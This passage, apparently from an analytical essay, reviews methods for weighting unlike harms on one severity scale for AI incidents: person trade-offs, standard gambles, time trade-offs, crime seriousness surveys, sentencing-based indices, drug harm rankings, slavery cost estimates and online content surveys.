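Doctor and colleagues identified three conditions that people's preferences must meet for the usual formula to be valid. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which individuals benefit. Marginality means that only each person's own chances matter, so a policy with a 50% chance of curing everyone and a 50% chance of curing nobody would be exactly as good as one that is certain to cure half the people, chosen at random. Additivity means that two small improvements are worth as much as one large improvement that covers the same distance.

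They tested the last two conditions on 113 students in the United States and the Netherlands. For additivity, the students considered one group of patients in fair health and an equally large group in poor health. Policy A would raise the fair group to good health and the poor group to fair health. Policy B would raise the poor group to good health and leave the fair group as it was. Either way, one group ends up in good health and the other in fair health, so additivity implies that the policies are equally good. Most students chose A, apparently because everybody gains something. For marginality, about 40% of the students gave the answer the condition requires in each of two tests, but only about 25% did so in both.

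The failure of additivity matters less for AI harms than for health states. Health researchers rely on additivity when they subtract one state's value from another's to value moving a patient between them. Each AI harm description starts from the same good health, so judges can compare every harm with death directly, without subtracting. Doctor and colleagues show that anonymity and marginality are enough for such direct comparisons. Additivity would matter again if raters scored a case involving several harms by adding their weights. For example, Angela Lipps says that she was both wrongly jailed and injured in jail, and raters might add a weight for the injury to a weight for the imprisonment.

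The failures of multiplication are harder to reconcile with the theory. Even in its less demanding version, each answer is a ratio between two fixed values, so the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C. The answers of the 39 students who failed this test therefore fit neither version.

### The conflict with the Pareto principle

Even perfectly consistent answers can produce totals that violate the Pareto principle, a basic requirement in welfare economics. Under this principle, a change is an improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody is against it. Østerdal (2004), in *QALYs, Person Trade-Offs, and the Pareto Principle*, proves that a total built from person trade-off weights generally violates the principle. The total satisfies it only if every individual would make the same trades within their own life as the weights imply between people.

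An example with some of Østerdal's numbers shows the conflict. Suppose everyone regards a year with a certain illness as equal to half a year in full health. When they consider other people, they want to give some priority to the sick, so they say that an extra year for 1,500 sick people is as good as an extra year for 1,000 healthy ones. The trade-off then values a year with the illness at 1,000/1,500, or two-thirds of a healthy year, rather than half.

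Suppose a patient can have either ten years with the illness or six years in full health, and the choice affects nobody else. The patient considers the ten years equal to five healthy ones, and so prefers the six years in full health. Under the trade-off weights, the ten years equal 6.7 healthy ones and are the better option. A health service that followed the weights would make the patient worse off in the patient's own opinion without helping anyone.

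The same thing could happen with AI harms. Suppose each resident of a town considers one risk of a psychotic episode as bad as ten equal risks of being the victim of a deepfake. When they think about the town as a whole, they give priority to whoever is worst off and judge one episode equal to 30 deepfakes. A new rule for chatbots would prevent one episode but lead to 20 more deepfakes, with everyone equally at risk. Every resident would oppose the rule on their own behalf, yet it would reduce total harm on a severity scale based on their judgments about the town. A defender of priority for the worst off might accept that result, because the person spared the episode gains far more than any deepfake victim loses. But that is an argument about how to distribute harm, and someone looking at the severity scale would not know that its scores already reflect a decision on that question.

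Østerdal objects only to putting person trade-offs into a sum as if they measured how bad a condition is for the person who has it. He suggests combining them with the trades each person would make within their own life. The difference between the two answers estimates how strongly people care about inequality.

### Severity mixed with fairness

The method suits AI incidents because regulators have to compare harms to other people, often in very different numbers, and a person trade-off gets judges to think in those terms. In the group that chose between saving healthy and paralysed people, 45% imagined having the condition themselves when trading years of life, but only 9% did so when trading people.

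However, judges who think as public officials also apply their views on fairness. Some want to treat every life equally, some want to help the worst off first, and the students in Doctor and colleagues' experiment wanted everyone to get something. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues regard this as a strength of the method for setting health priorities. It is a drawback for a severity scale, because if the weights already included extra priority for the worst-off victims, a regulator who added that priority would count it twice.

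How much fairness affects the answers seems to depend on the comparison. In the same interviews, 68% of people choosing between two groups at risk of death mentioned equality, discrimination or the claims of the worse off. Only 5% did when choosing between saving lives and preventing paraplegia, and 15% when choosing between curing breathlessness and curing leg pain. Comparisons of AI harms look more like the last two, since they compare different harms rather than asking whose life is worth more. The groups were small, though, and people may not mention all their reasons. Researchers could also reduce the influence of fairness by asking how many deepfakes would together be as bad as one death, without mentioning programmes or whom to help.

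## Standard gamble: asking what risk of death people would accept

A standard gamble keeps views on fairness out of the answers by asking people about a risk that only they would run. Each person chooses between living with a harm for certain and taking a treatment that removes it completely with probability p and otherwise kills them. An interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. The worse the harm, the greater the risk of death the person should accept to be rid of it.

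### From an accepted risk to a weight

The conversion into a weight comes from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The zero and the unit are free choices, as in Celsius, so researchers give death a utility of 0 and life without the harm a utility of 1. When the two options are equally good,

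utility of living with the harm = (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p

The severity weight is 1 − p, the difference in value between a life with the harm and a life without it. This equals the largest risk of death that the person would accept to avoid the harm.

Suppose someone would accept at most a 2% risk of death to undo the psychotic episode in the harm descriptions. Then p is 0.98 and the weight is 0.02, so fifty episodes would be as bad as one death. The person trade-off example gave the episode a weight of 0.05, which made twenty episodes as bad as one death.

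The derivation assumes that a change of one percentage point in a risk matters equally at any starting level, so going from 0% to 1% is no worse than going from 50% to 51%. It also assumes that people judge each outcome by how good it is, not by whether it is a gain or a loss from where they started, and that they would accept some risk of death, however small. Judges would also have to imagine being the 40-year-old in the description, because someone with few years left has less to lose and might accept a larger risk.

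### Risks to oneself and risks to others

A thoughtful person could give a weight of 0.02 in the standard gamble and 0.05 in the person trade-off, because the first measures the risk they would take for their own sake and the second measures how they would share out protection among strangers. A mother might refuse a risk of death above 2% because her children depend on her, and still think that preventing twenty strangers' episodes is as good as preventing one stranger's death.

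In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) asked the same 297 people in the UK both kinds of question. The outcomes were whole life situations, including career, relationships and fitness. In one question, respondents imagined being in the worst of five situations, with serious mental and physical health problems. A treatment would either move them up to the next situation or kill them. The median respondent accepted a 1 in 5 risk of death but not a 1 in 2 risk. Respondents also imagined being policymakers and decided whether to adopt a policy that would improve most people's lives by the same step but kill the rest. The median respondent accepted 1 death in 100 people but not 1 in 10.

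The instructions told respondents that the policy would affect them too, though they couldn't know how, so their own risk was the same in both questions. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may have worried about how a policymaker would look, or been unsure what others would want. The difference is in the opposite direction from the invented example, because caution about deaths makes the other harm count for less. But respondents acting as policymakers would have caused the deaths, whereas people answering a person trade-off choose only which harms to prevent.

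### Trading years instead of risks

The time trade-off is a close relative of the standard gamble that replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. In an example from Wiedermann and Frick, a person finds ten years with frequent headaches as good as seven years without them. The weight is the share of life given up:

weight = 1 − (years without the harm ÷ years with it) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3

If someone with 40 years left to live would give up about ten months of life to undo the psychotic episode, the episode gets a weight of 0.02, the same as in the gamble.

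This calculation assumes that every year of life counts equally. Most people care more about the next few years than about distant ones, and the years they trade away come last. They may give up more time than they would if all years mattered equally, which makes the weight too high. The standard gamble avoids this problem because people have the same number of years to live whether they live with the harm or are cured of it.

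Neither method, as described so far, can produce a weight above 1, but some people consider certain conditions worse than death, as a quarter of the European panellists did with quadriplegia. For them, the gamble is reversed, so that the certain option is immediate death and the treatment restores full health with probability p but otherwise leaves them with the condition. If a person is indifferent between the two options, the condition's weight is 1/(1 − p). A person who would take the treatment only if the chance of a cure was at least 20% gives the condition a weight of 1.25. At 90% the weight is 10 and at 99% it is 100, so a few such answers can dominate an average.

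*Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) used the composite time trade-off with 150 members of the public. This method also covers conditions that people consider worse than death, usually by adding ten healthy years before ten years with the condition. If a person would rather have five healthy years and then die, they are giving up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the weight is 1.5. Nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years, so the weight can't exceed 2. The design of the question therefore partly determines how much worse than death a harm appears.

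### Why people may accept too little risk

Oliver (2003) reports in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble* that some researchers have called the method the gold standard for valuing health, because medical decisions nearly always involve risk. Yet none of the 22 disability-weight studies that Haagsma and colleagues reviewed used it. Critics object that it measures people's attitude to risk as much as the severity of a condition.

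Standard gambles usually produce lower harm weights than time trade-offs for the same condition. In *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities…*, Bleichrodt (2002) attributes much of this difference to the ways people depart from expected utility theory.

One is probability weighting, the tendency to treat probabilities below about 35% as larger than they are and those above it as smaller. The chance of a cure in a standard gamble is usually well above 35%, so people tend to underweight it. In Bleichrodt's example, a person demands a 70% chance of a cure, which implies a weight of 0.30. But if the person treats 70% as only 55%, the true weight is 0.45.

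Another is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A person who imagines already having the harm will probably see the cure as a gain and death as a loss, and so demand better odds. People may also focus on the units they answer in. In a time trade-off those are years, which makes people reluctant to give any up. The table restates Bleichrodt's conclusions as effects on harm weights.

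| Source of bias | Standard gamble weight | Time trade-off weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distant years matter less | No effect | Too high |
| Probability weighting | Usually too low | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too low | Too low |
| Focus on the units of the answer | Unclear | Too low |

Bleichrodt suggests that the biases in the time trade-off may roughly cancel out, which would make it more accurate than the standard gamble. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) doubt this in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*. They measured how 43 people valued future years and found that the bias that makes time trade-off weights too high was very small and could not offset the others. They conclude that both methods probably make harms look milder than they are, and that the gamble does so more.

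The better method may also depend on whether the choice involves risk. *Testing the predictive validity of the time trade-off and the standard gamble* compared both methods with people's actual rankings and choices. The time trade-off matched best for choices without risk, and a corrected standard gamble matched best for choices with risk. A severity scale compares harms that have already happened, which favours the time trade-off.

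Oliver found a more basic inconsistency by changing the worst outcome. His 30 respondents, all students or graduates, compared lengths of life in good health. When the gamble was between a cure and immediate death, the median respondent wanted a 75% chance of 40 years before giving up a certain 10 years, and a 90% chance before giving up a certain 20. On a scale where death is 0 and 40 years is 1, these answers give 10 years a utility of 0.75 and 20 years a utility of 0.90. If the bad outcome is 10 years instead of death, a person with those utilities should give up the certain 20 years for a 60% chance of 40 years, because 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90.

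When a shorter life replaced death as the worst outcome, respondents tended to demand better odds than their earlier answers implied. Three of the four tests that made this change showed a significant inconsistency, while the three that changed only the best outcome showed none. People seem reluctant to risk the worst outcome on offer, whatever it is.

On each of Oliver's three basic questions, at least one respondent refused any risk of death, even for 30 extra years of life. In the survey by Cooper and colleagues, 17% of respondents left some gambles unfinished, and some said that choices about death made them uncomfortable. Excluding the lethal gambles raised the share who finished to 90%.

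Taken literally, a refusal gives the harm a weight of 0. That is hard to believe of someone who would drive to a hospital to have the same harm treated, since driving also carries a small risk of death. The refusal might reflect a religious objection or a dislike of the question. (Van Osch and colleagues excluded one respondent who said, "God decides what will happen, not I.")

Nobody's life is really at stake in a standard gamble, but this doesn't seem to affect people's answers much. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, gave some respondents a reward designed to make honest answers in their interest. Among 498 Dutch students and 1,298 American adults, the reward made no difference to answers in either the standard gamble or the time trade-off. They concede that it is hard to explain to respondents why honesty is in their interest under such a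 scheme, so some may have ignored it.

### Chained gambles

Oliver (2005) says in *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes* that a gamble against death is too crude for minor or temporary conditions. The usual remedy is to chain two gambles, comparing the mild harm with a worse one and the worse one with death. Suppose a person would accept at most a 5% risk of the psychotic episode to undo the broken leg. If the episode weighs 0.02, the leg weighs 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so a thousand broken legs weigh as much as one death.

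Chaining replaces one tiny probability with two that people can more easily imagine. But it also changes the worst outcome, which is what caused the inconsistencies in Oliver's earlier experiment. Since his respondents became too cautious when the worst outcome was no longer death, a chain would probably make the broken leg look milder than a direct gamble would. Errors also multiply, so if each answer is half what it should be, the weight is a quarter of what it should be.

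Another fix, the lottery equivalents method, removes the certain option and asks people to compare two gambles. Oliver found that it was also partly inconsistent.

### Corrections from prospect theory

Researchers can instead keep the original question and correct the answers. The corrections come from prospect theory, a description of how people actually choose, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a formula that allows for both probability weighting and loss aversion:

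weight = λ × b / (a + λ × b)

Here a is how much the chance of a cure counts in the person's decision, b is how much the risk of death counts, and λ, usually 2.25, is how much a loss matters relative to an equal gain. If people counted probabilities at their stated values and λ were 1, the formula would reduce to 1 − p. With the usual estimates of probability weighting, a 98% chance of a cure counts as 87% and a 2% risk of death as 6.2%.

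The table applies several versions of the correction to the person who accepts a 2% risk to undo the psychotic episode.

| Assumption about the person | Weight of the episode | Episodes equal to one death |
|---|---|---|
| Follows expected utility theory | 0.02 | 50 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.044 | 23 |
| Probability weighting, and sees every outcome as a loss | 0.062 | 16 |
| Probability weighting, and sees every outcome as a gain | 0.13 | 8 |
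| Probability weighting and loss aversion | 0.14 | 7 |

The same answer can therefore mean that one death is as bad as 50 episodes or as bad as 7, and the respondent does not choose which. Van Osch and colleagues favour the last row, because people in a standard gamble probably treat the certain harm as their starting point. However, the usual estimates might not apply to choices about death, because they come from a 1992 experiment in which 25 people made choices about money.

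The corrections have had some success. Bleichrodt and colleagues used them to reconcile the version of the gamble that varies the probability with the version that varies the certain outcome. In Oliver's 2003 experiment, correcting for loss aversion alone cut the number of failed consistency tests from three of seven to one, but correcting for probability weighting alone raised it to five.

In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured each person's loss aversion and probability weighting instead of using the borrowed estimates. They asked 99 students to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and dropped two who would not give up any of that time. The table shows the average results as harm weights.

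| Condition | Gamble | Time trade-off | Gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight pain and slight problems with usual activities | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Severe pain, with slight to moderate problems in walking, self-care and usual activities | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

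After correction, the two methods no longer differed significantly, but both could still be wrong. Under the corrected weights, slight problems with walking and usual activities are about half as bad as being dead, while the standard Dutch weight for that condition is 0.124. Lipman and colleagues think their young, healthy sample partly explains the gap, which was already large before the correction.

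Cooper and colleagues object on democratic grounds to correcting answers at all, because a correction replaces what people said with a model's estimate of what they meant. This objection is strongest when a government is deciding which risks to impose on people, since their dislike of gambling with their lives is then a good reason for caution. It is weaker for a severity scale, because if someone refuses a treatment out of fear of gambling, we learn little from that fear about how bad the harm was. Some correction therefore seems justified, but nobody yet knows how large it should be.

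### Gambling on the six harms

The psychotic episode is the easiest of the six descriptions to use in a standard gamble, because people can imagine a treatment for it and might accept a risk of death large enough to think about. Death is the anchor for the scale, so it doesn't need a gamble.

A broken leg is too mild for the standard gamble. By the earlier calculation from disability weights, about 2,700 broken legs equal one death, so a person who agreed with those weights would accept a 1 in 2,700 risk of death to avoid one broken leg. Few people have a clear sense of how that risk differs from 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000. Correcting for how people weigh probabilities doesn't help, because, according to Cooper and colleagues, nobody has measured this for probabilities below 1%. When they extended one published curve to a risk of one in a million, they found that the risk would count in a decision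 as if it were 2,000 times larger, or 30,000 times larger for the most extreme person in that study.

A time trade-off would be easier to understand here. For someone with 40 years left, a weight of 1 in 2,700 means dying about five days earlier. But many people might give up five days at the end of a long life without much thought, or refuse to give up any.

Harms that involve rights pose a different problem because there is no treatment to gamble on. A drug might relieve the fear of prison that follows a wrongful arrest, but the police would still have jailed an innocent person. A judge who accepted a small risk of death to take the drug would be valuing only the distress. No treatment could make thirty acquaintances forget a deepfake. Money could make up for much of the harm from the stopped benefits, so judges may wonder why anyone would risk their life instead of demanding the money.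 A parent whose children also went hungry would be gambling partly on the children's behalf, and might leave them without a parent.

Researchers could describe two futures instead of a treatment. In one, the police wrongly arrest you next year and jail you for a night. In the other, they don't arrest you, but you have a small extra risk of dying in a crash. Because the second future avoids the arrest itself, this version covers the wrong as well as the distress. The life situations that Cooper and colleagues described show that people can make such choices about more than their health, although the personal gambles in that study still had a medical setting.

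The extra risk would probably still be too small for people to judge, so the arrest would have to be compared with death in two steps. People could first say what risk of ten years in prison after a wrongful conviction they would accept to avoid the night in jail, and then what risk of death they would accept to avoid the ten years. Innocent defendants face a similar choice when a prosecutor offers them a light sentence for pleading guilty and they risk a much longer one if they go to trial.

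The standard gamble is harder to adapt to group harms. A resident can accept a risk of death to avoid their own wrongful arrest, but they have no authority to accept that risk for a thousand neighbours. Researchers could ask each resident to choose between policies for the whole town without knowing who would be harmed, as Cooper and colleagues did. The answers would reflect views about fairness and responsibility as well as severity, as answers to person trade-offs do.

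## Earlier scales that combined unlike harms

The health surveys behind these methods left out rights-based harms. Researchers in other fields have put violence, theft, discrimination and lost liberty on one list. Most of them asked people to give each harm a number instead of using trades or gambles.

### Rating crimes against a stolen bicycle

The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang wanted a crime index that gave a murder more weight than a picked pocket. For *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), they wrote 141 one-sentence descriptions of offences. Thurstone had compared 19 offences in pairs, but 141 would have made 9,870 pairs, so Sellin and Wolfgang used magnitude estimation. In this method, judges learn that a reference case scores, say, 10, and then give 20 to anything twice as serious and 5 to anything half as serious. The final weights came from students at the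 University of Pennsylvania, who rated 21 of the descriptions.

In 1977 Wolfgang and other colleagues used the method to survey 60,000 American adults. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics published the results as *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985). Interviewers told each person that stealing a bicycle parked on the street scored 10, then asked them to rate 25 crimes from a list of 204. The researchers averaged the ratings and expressed each crime's severity as a multiple of the severity of stealing one dollar.

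| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| The same bomb kills one person | 43.9 |
| A man stabs his wife to death | 39.2 |
| A woman stabs her husband to death | 27.9 |
| The bomb explodes but injures nobody | 24.5 |
| A would-be killer's gun misfires and the victim escapes unharmed | 16.4 |
| A man beats a stranger with his fists, and the stranger needs hospital care | 11.8 |
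| A police officer knowingly makes a false arrest | 9.6 |
| A burglar steals $1,000 from a home | 9.6 |
| A person beats a victim with his fists, and the victim needs hospital care | 6.9 |
| An employer refuses to hire a qualified person because of race | 6.4 |

Ordinary people were evidently willing to compare a false arrest with a burglary or a beating, but it is harder to say whether they considered the false arrest worse than the beating. Two nearly identical descriptions of a beating scored 11.8 and 6.9, and the false arrest scored between them. The researchers had noticed a few other inconsistencies like this and suggested that they arose because nobody rated all 204 items.

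The scores also reflect blame. The misfiring gun scores higher than both beatings, although it hurt nobody. A death by stabbing scores 39.2 or 27.9 depending on which spouse dies, perhaps because respondents considered how well each victim could defend themselves. The officer in the false arrest example "knowingly" makes the arrest, so its score can't be applied to the case of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested by mistake.

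Most of the criticism was about adding up the scores. In 1974, Pease, Ireson and Thorpe asked 286 people how serious two offences of the same type were compared with one. Only 32% said twice as serious, and 48% said less than that. In a follow-up with 222 people, 75% said less than twice as serious. Wolfgang and colleagues replied that such questions don't measure how far off the totals would be. They cited a study in which 118 students at Florida State University rated complicated crimes directly, and their ratings had a 0.97 correlation with the sums of the scores for each part. But for one of the 20 crimes, the sum was 37.3 and the direct rating only 16.3.

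Responses to the national survey suggest that people don't judge severity by adding up harms. A bomb that killed twenty people scored only 1.6 times as much as one that killed one person. Even after subtracting the 24.5 points for a bomb that hurts nobody, twenty deaths count about two and a half times as much as one. Scores for theft also rose far more slowly than the amount stolen, with 1.7 for stealing $10 from outside a building and 10.9 for stealing $10,000.

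Other researchers repeated the 1964 exercise in Canada, Puerto Rico, Taiwan and Norway, and found that the order of the offences held up well but the ratios between them less so. Tarald Kvålseth found in 1980 that the ratings of 25 Norwegian students had a correlation of 0.90 with earlier Canadian ones, but the curve linking the two sets had an exponent of 0.62. This means that a crime the Norwegians considered 100 times as bad as another would have been only about 17 times as bad to the Canadians. Robert Figlio had already found much the same among 933 students and prisoners in the United States, who agreed on the order of the crimes, less on the distances between them, and little on how much harm each crime did.

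In 1974, Alfred Blumstein questioned whether weighting crimes by seriousness was worth the expense. When he weighted the FBI's crime counts for 1960 to 1972, the weighted totals had a correlation of 0.9994 with the unweighted ones. Stanley Turner answered that few people make decisions about the national total. For a prosecutor who has to choose between two defendants, he said, the seriousness of each case matters a great deal. The official with one investigator faces the same kind of choice.

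### Sentences in place of surveys

The law is a cheaper source of weights. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) weights each type of crime by the punishment in the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. According to the University of Cambridge, the weight is the number of days in prison at the lowest starting point for someone with no previous convictions. The researchers convert hours of community service into days and use the minimum wage to convert fines. The starting point is 15 years for murder and five for rape, so the weights are 5,475 and 1,825 days, and three rapes count the same as one murder.

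Canada and England and Wales also have official indices based on sentences, but these use the sentences that courts actually pass. Statistics Canada multiplies the share of convicted offenders who go to prison by the average length of their sentences. The Office for National Statistics also averages actual sentences for England and Wales, and includes community orders and fines. Actual sentences depend partly on each offender's record, which has no bearing on what happened to the victim. This is a good reason to prefer sentencing starting points.

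Sentencing starting points still include blame, because the definitions of offences do. A pedestrian killed by a careless driver loses as much as one killed on purpose, but the drivers' sentences differ greatly. The problem is worse for AI incidents, because many of them involve no crime. Nobody is likely to go to prison for the robot that knocked down Trudy Perez, or for a police employee's honest mistake with a face recognition program. A scale based on sentences would then give both a fractured spine and a night in jail a score of zero.

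New harms are also hard to weight. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the crime harm index?* explains that offences under Britain's Online Safety Act had no sentencing guidelines when they joined the index, so its compilers borrowed the weights of "near" offences. The new offences include sharing real or faked intimate images without consent. The weight of a sexualised deepfake therefore depended on which older offence the compilers considered similar.

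Sherman defends using sentencing guidelines because an index has to be cheap, reliable and democratic. The guidelines are free to use, produce the same score for everyone and come from a public body instead of a researcher's questionnaire. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing reports that London's Metropolitan Police use the index to rank people suspected of violence against women and girls by the harm in the reports against them, and that by March 2025 officers had charged 126 of these people with 574 offences. This use shows that the index is practical, but not that five years for rape and 15 for murder reflect the harm to victims. A legislature that doubled every sentence for rape would double the measured harm of rape without changing the harm to anyone who had been raped.

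### Swing weighting and the ranking of drugs

For *Drug harms in the UK* (2010), David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips had a panel of drug specialists score 20 drugs on 16 criteria at a one-day workshop. Nine criteria concerned harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven concerned harm to others, such as crime and environmental damage. On each criterion, the worst drug scored 100 and a harmless one would have scored 0.

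The panel then had to decide how much each criterion mattered, and used swing weighting to do it. In this method, judges compare the whole range on one criterion with the whole range on another. They might ask whether going from no deaths by overdose to the number caused by the worst drug matters more than going from no crime to the crime caused by the worst drug. The criterion with the most important range gets the highest weight, and the others get a fraction of it. A drug's total is

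total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 16 × score 16)

with weights that add up to 1. Alcohol came first with 72 out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54.

The method could work for AI harms, but swing weights apply only to the list of harms they were set for. Suppose the worst injury on a list is a broken leg, the worst rights violation is a night in jail, and the people setting the weights consider the two ranges equally important. Adding paralysis to the list would make the range of injuries much wider, so injury would need a higher weight even though nobody's views had changed.

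Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, criticised both the arithmetic and the purpose of the panel's ranking of drug harms. The panel had scored harm to users per person, but harm to others mostly for the country as a whole. Tobacco and the sedative GHB both scored 37 for harm to users, and their overall scores were 26 for tobacco and 19 for GHB. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users, so few people would believe that tobacco does just a third more harm to society than GHB.

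Their larger complaint is that one ranking can't serve different decisions. Someone choosing a drug needs to know the harm per use. A legislature needs to know how total harm would change under a different law, which a score for the present situation doesn't show. The order of two drugs can even reverse from one policy to another. In their example, legalising cocaine in the United States would reduce violence in Mexico more than legalising marijuana would. But decriminalising only the possession of marijuana might reduce that violence, because users could grow their own, while doing the same for cocaine might increase it. They would rather give politicians a table with a row for each drug under each policy and a column for each type of harm, and let the politicians weigh the harms.

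According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt replied that his 2007 ranking "ain't perfect" but was good enough to be useful. He argued that politicians already reduce each drug to a single point when they put it in a legal class, so they may as well do it with evidence. This fairly answers the proposal for a table, since someone has to combine the columns eventually, but it does not fix the mixture of individual and national harm.

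The criticism about policies applies less to a severity scale for AI incidents, because the incidents have already happened and raters don't have to predict what a new law would do. The criticism applies again when someone uses severity scores to decide which technology to ban.

In a more recent American ranking, 17 experts, including three with personal experience of drug use, rated every drug except cannabis as more harmful to users than to others, according to Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026). They therefore rated alcohol as mainly a danger to the drinker, whereas the British panel had ranked it first largely because of its harm to others. The Americans also ranked legal consequences fairly high among the harms, though an arrest for possession, for example, results from the law and not the drug.

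### Putting a price on slavery

Modern slavery is a useful test because losing one's liberty is the core of the wrong. Reed, Roe and colleagues (2018), in *The economic and social costs of modern slavery*, estimated its cost for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. They calculated the physical and emotional harm in four steps:

cost = likelihood of an injury × loss of health while it lasts × duration in years × value of a healthy year

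Reed and colleagues based their estimates of lost health mostly on the disability weights of the Global Burden of Disease study, and valued a healthy year at about £70,000. To estimate how likely each injury was, they asked 17 support workers and four police officers to describe a typical case, and combined the answers with a national survey of crime victims. They did not interview people who had been enslaved, partly because the questions could have distressed them.

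Reed and colleagues illustrate their method with bruising. A typical victim of sexual exploitation suffers about 117 minor bruises over nine months. Each bruise lasts 10.5 days and reduces health by 2.6% during that time. Together, the bruises take away 8.7% of a year of healthy life, valued at roughly £6,100. The researchers made the same calculation for other injuries and for depression, fear and addiction, then added the results.

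| Type of slavery | Rapes in a typical case | Emotional harm | Physical harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour exploitation | 0 | £256,940 | £11,510 | £268,450 |
| Sexual exploitation | 388 | £229,480 | £41,420 | £270,890 |
| Domestic servitude | 1 | £259,440 | £10,590 | £281,150 |

(The two parts for domestic servitude add up to £270,030, a gap too large to be rounding.)

A case with 388 rapes is rated less than 1% worse than a case with none. The method makes this almost inevitable, because the interviewees thought that practically every victim of every type suffers depression, fear and anxiety. The estimate already includes those conditions in full, so each rape adds mainly physical injuries. Emotional harm is even higher for labour exploitation, because the interviewees thought alcohol dependence was more common among its victims.

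Like the DALY, the formula has no term for lost liberty. Confinement is counted only in a separate estimate of lost time and output, which is £40,330 for a victim of labour exploitation. Reed and colleagues valued working days at the average wage for victims from the European Economic Area and assumed that other victims would not have been working in the UK, so the estimate depended partly on the victim's nationality.

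With services and policing included, the average cost was £328,720 per victim. Professional Security notes that only murder cost more, at £3.2 million, so about ten people in slavery count the same as one murder. The best defence of the estimate is that the Home Office costs other crimes in the same way, so they can be compared. Without a figure, officials might give slavery no weight when they compare the benefits of preventing different crimes. But using the same method for every crime doesn't correct for what the method leaves out, and it leaves out the most for crimes that consist mostly of a rights violation.

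### Fines for harmful posts

For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The survey covered 66 types of content, from clickbait to child exploitation, and each person saw half of them. Respondents could name any amount when asked how much they would fine whoever posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled the two answers and averaged them to measure severity.

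The countries' rankings agreed fairly well overall, with correlations from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. They agreed most at the top and bottom of the list. Every country put clickbait last or second to last, and each had at least one harm to children or other vulnerable people in its top six. In the middle, the countries often disagreed sharply. Posts showing self-injury ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another, and the ranks of 18 of the 66 types varied by at least half the length of the list.

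Intimate images shared without consent were among the disputed types. Egyptians ranked them as more severe than people in other countries did, while Brazilians and Americans ranked them as less severe. Countries might divide in the same way over the deepfake description, and a single international weight would hide that division.

Jiang and colleagues recommend open-ended answers over the usual five-point scale because a fixed top level hides how bad the worst harms are. American respondents rated child exploitation almost 15 times as severe as clickbait when they could name a fine of any size, but only 1.88 times as severe when they rated how upsetting each was from 1 to 5. Jiang and colleagues are right about the fixed top level, but neither ratio shows how many times worse one harm is than the other. Numbering the five levels from 0 to 4 would change the second ratio to about 2.5. The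 first ratio depends on a meaningful zero, which was lost when each person's answers were rescaled so that the lowest became zero and the highest became 550,000. Someone whose fines ranged from $100 to $200 ended up with the same extremes as someone whose fines ranged from nothing to a million dollars.

### Agreement and arbitrary choices

In each of these projects, a decision that the researchers hardly defended did much to fix how unlike harms compared.

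| Scale | Where there was agreement | Choice with little or no argument behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Crime surveys | The order of offences, across several countries | Describing the offender's intent in items meant to measure harm |
| Sentence indices | Not tested, since guidelines give one answer | Treating punishment as a measure of what the victim suffered |
| British drug ranking | Not known, since the panel agreed its scores together | Adding harm per user to harm to the whole country |
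| Slavery estimate | Fear and depression in practically every case | Using a list of harms with no entry for lost liberty |
| Online content survey | The mildest and the worst content | Giving fines and removal spending equal weight |

Both large surveys found more agreement about the order of harms than one might expect from such mixed lists. For AI harms, though, the agreement is where it is least useful, on obvious comparisons such as whether a death is worse than clickbait. A false arrest ranked about 90th of the 204 crimes in the American survey, near the middle of the list, and Jiang and colleagues found that countries disagreed most about items in the middle.

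## Rights violations and refusals to trade

Clearer descriptions and larger surveys might settle some of the disagreement about the middle of the list. But some critics would say that neither can settle how a false arrest compares with a beating, because a violated right does not belong on the same scale as an injury.

### Rights as limits on what others may do

Suppose a city's police use face recognition. Each year it helps them prevent one attack that would have fractured someone's spine, but it also leads them to jail nine innocent people for a night. Using the weights invented earlier, 0.2 for the fracture and 0.02 for each arrest, the system prevents 0.20 units of harm and causes 0.18, so total harm falls. Any of the nine could still object that the police had no right to jail them, even to save a stranger from injury.

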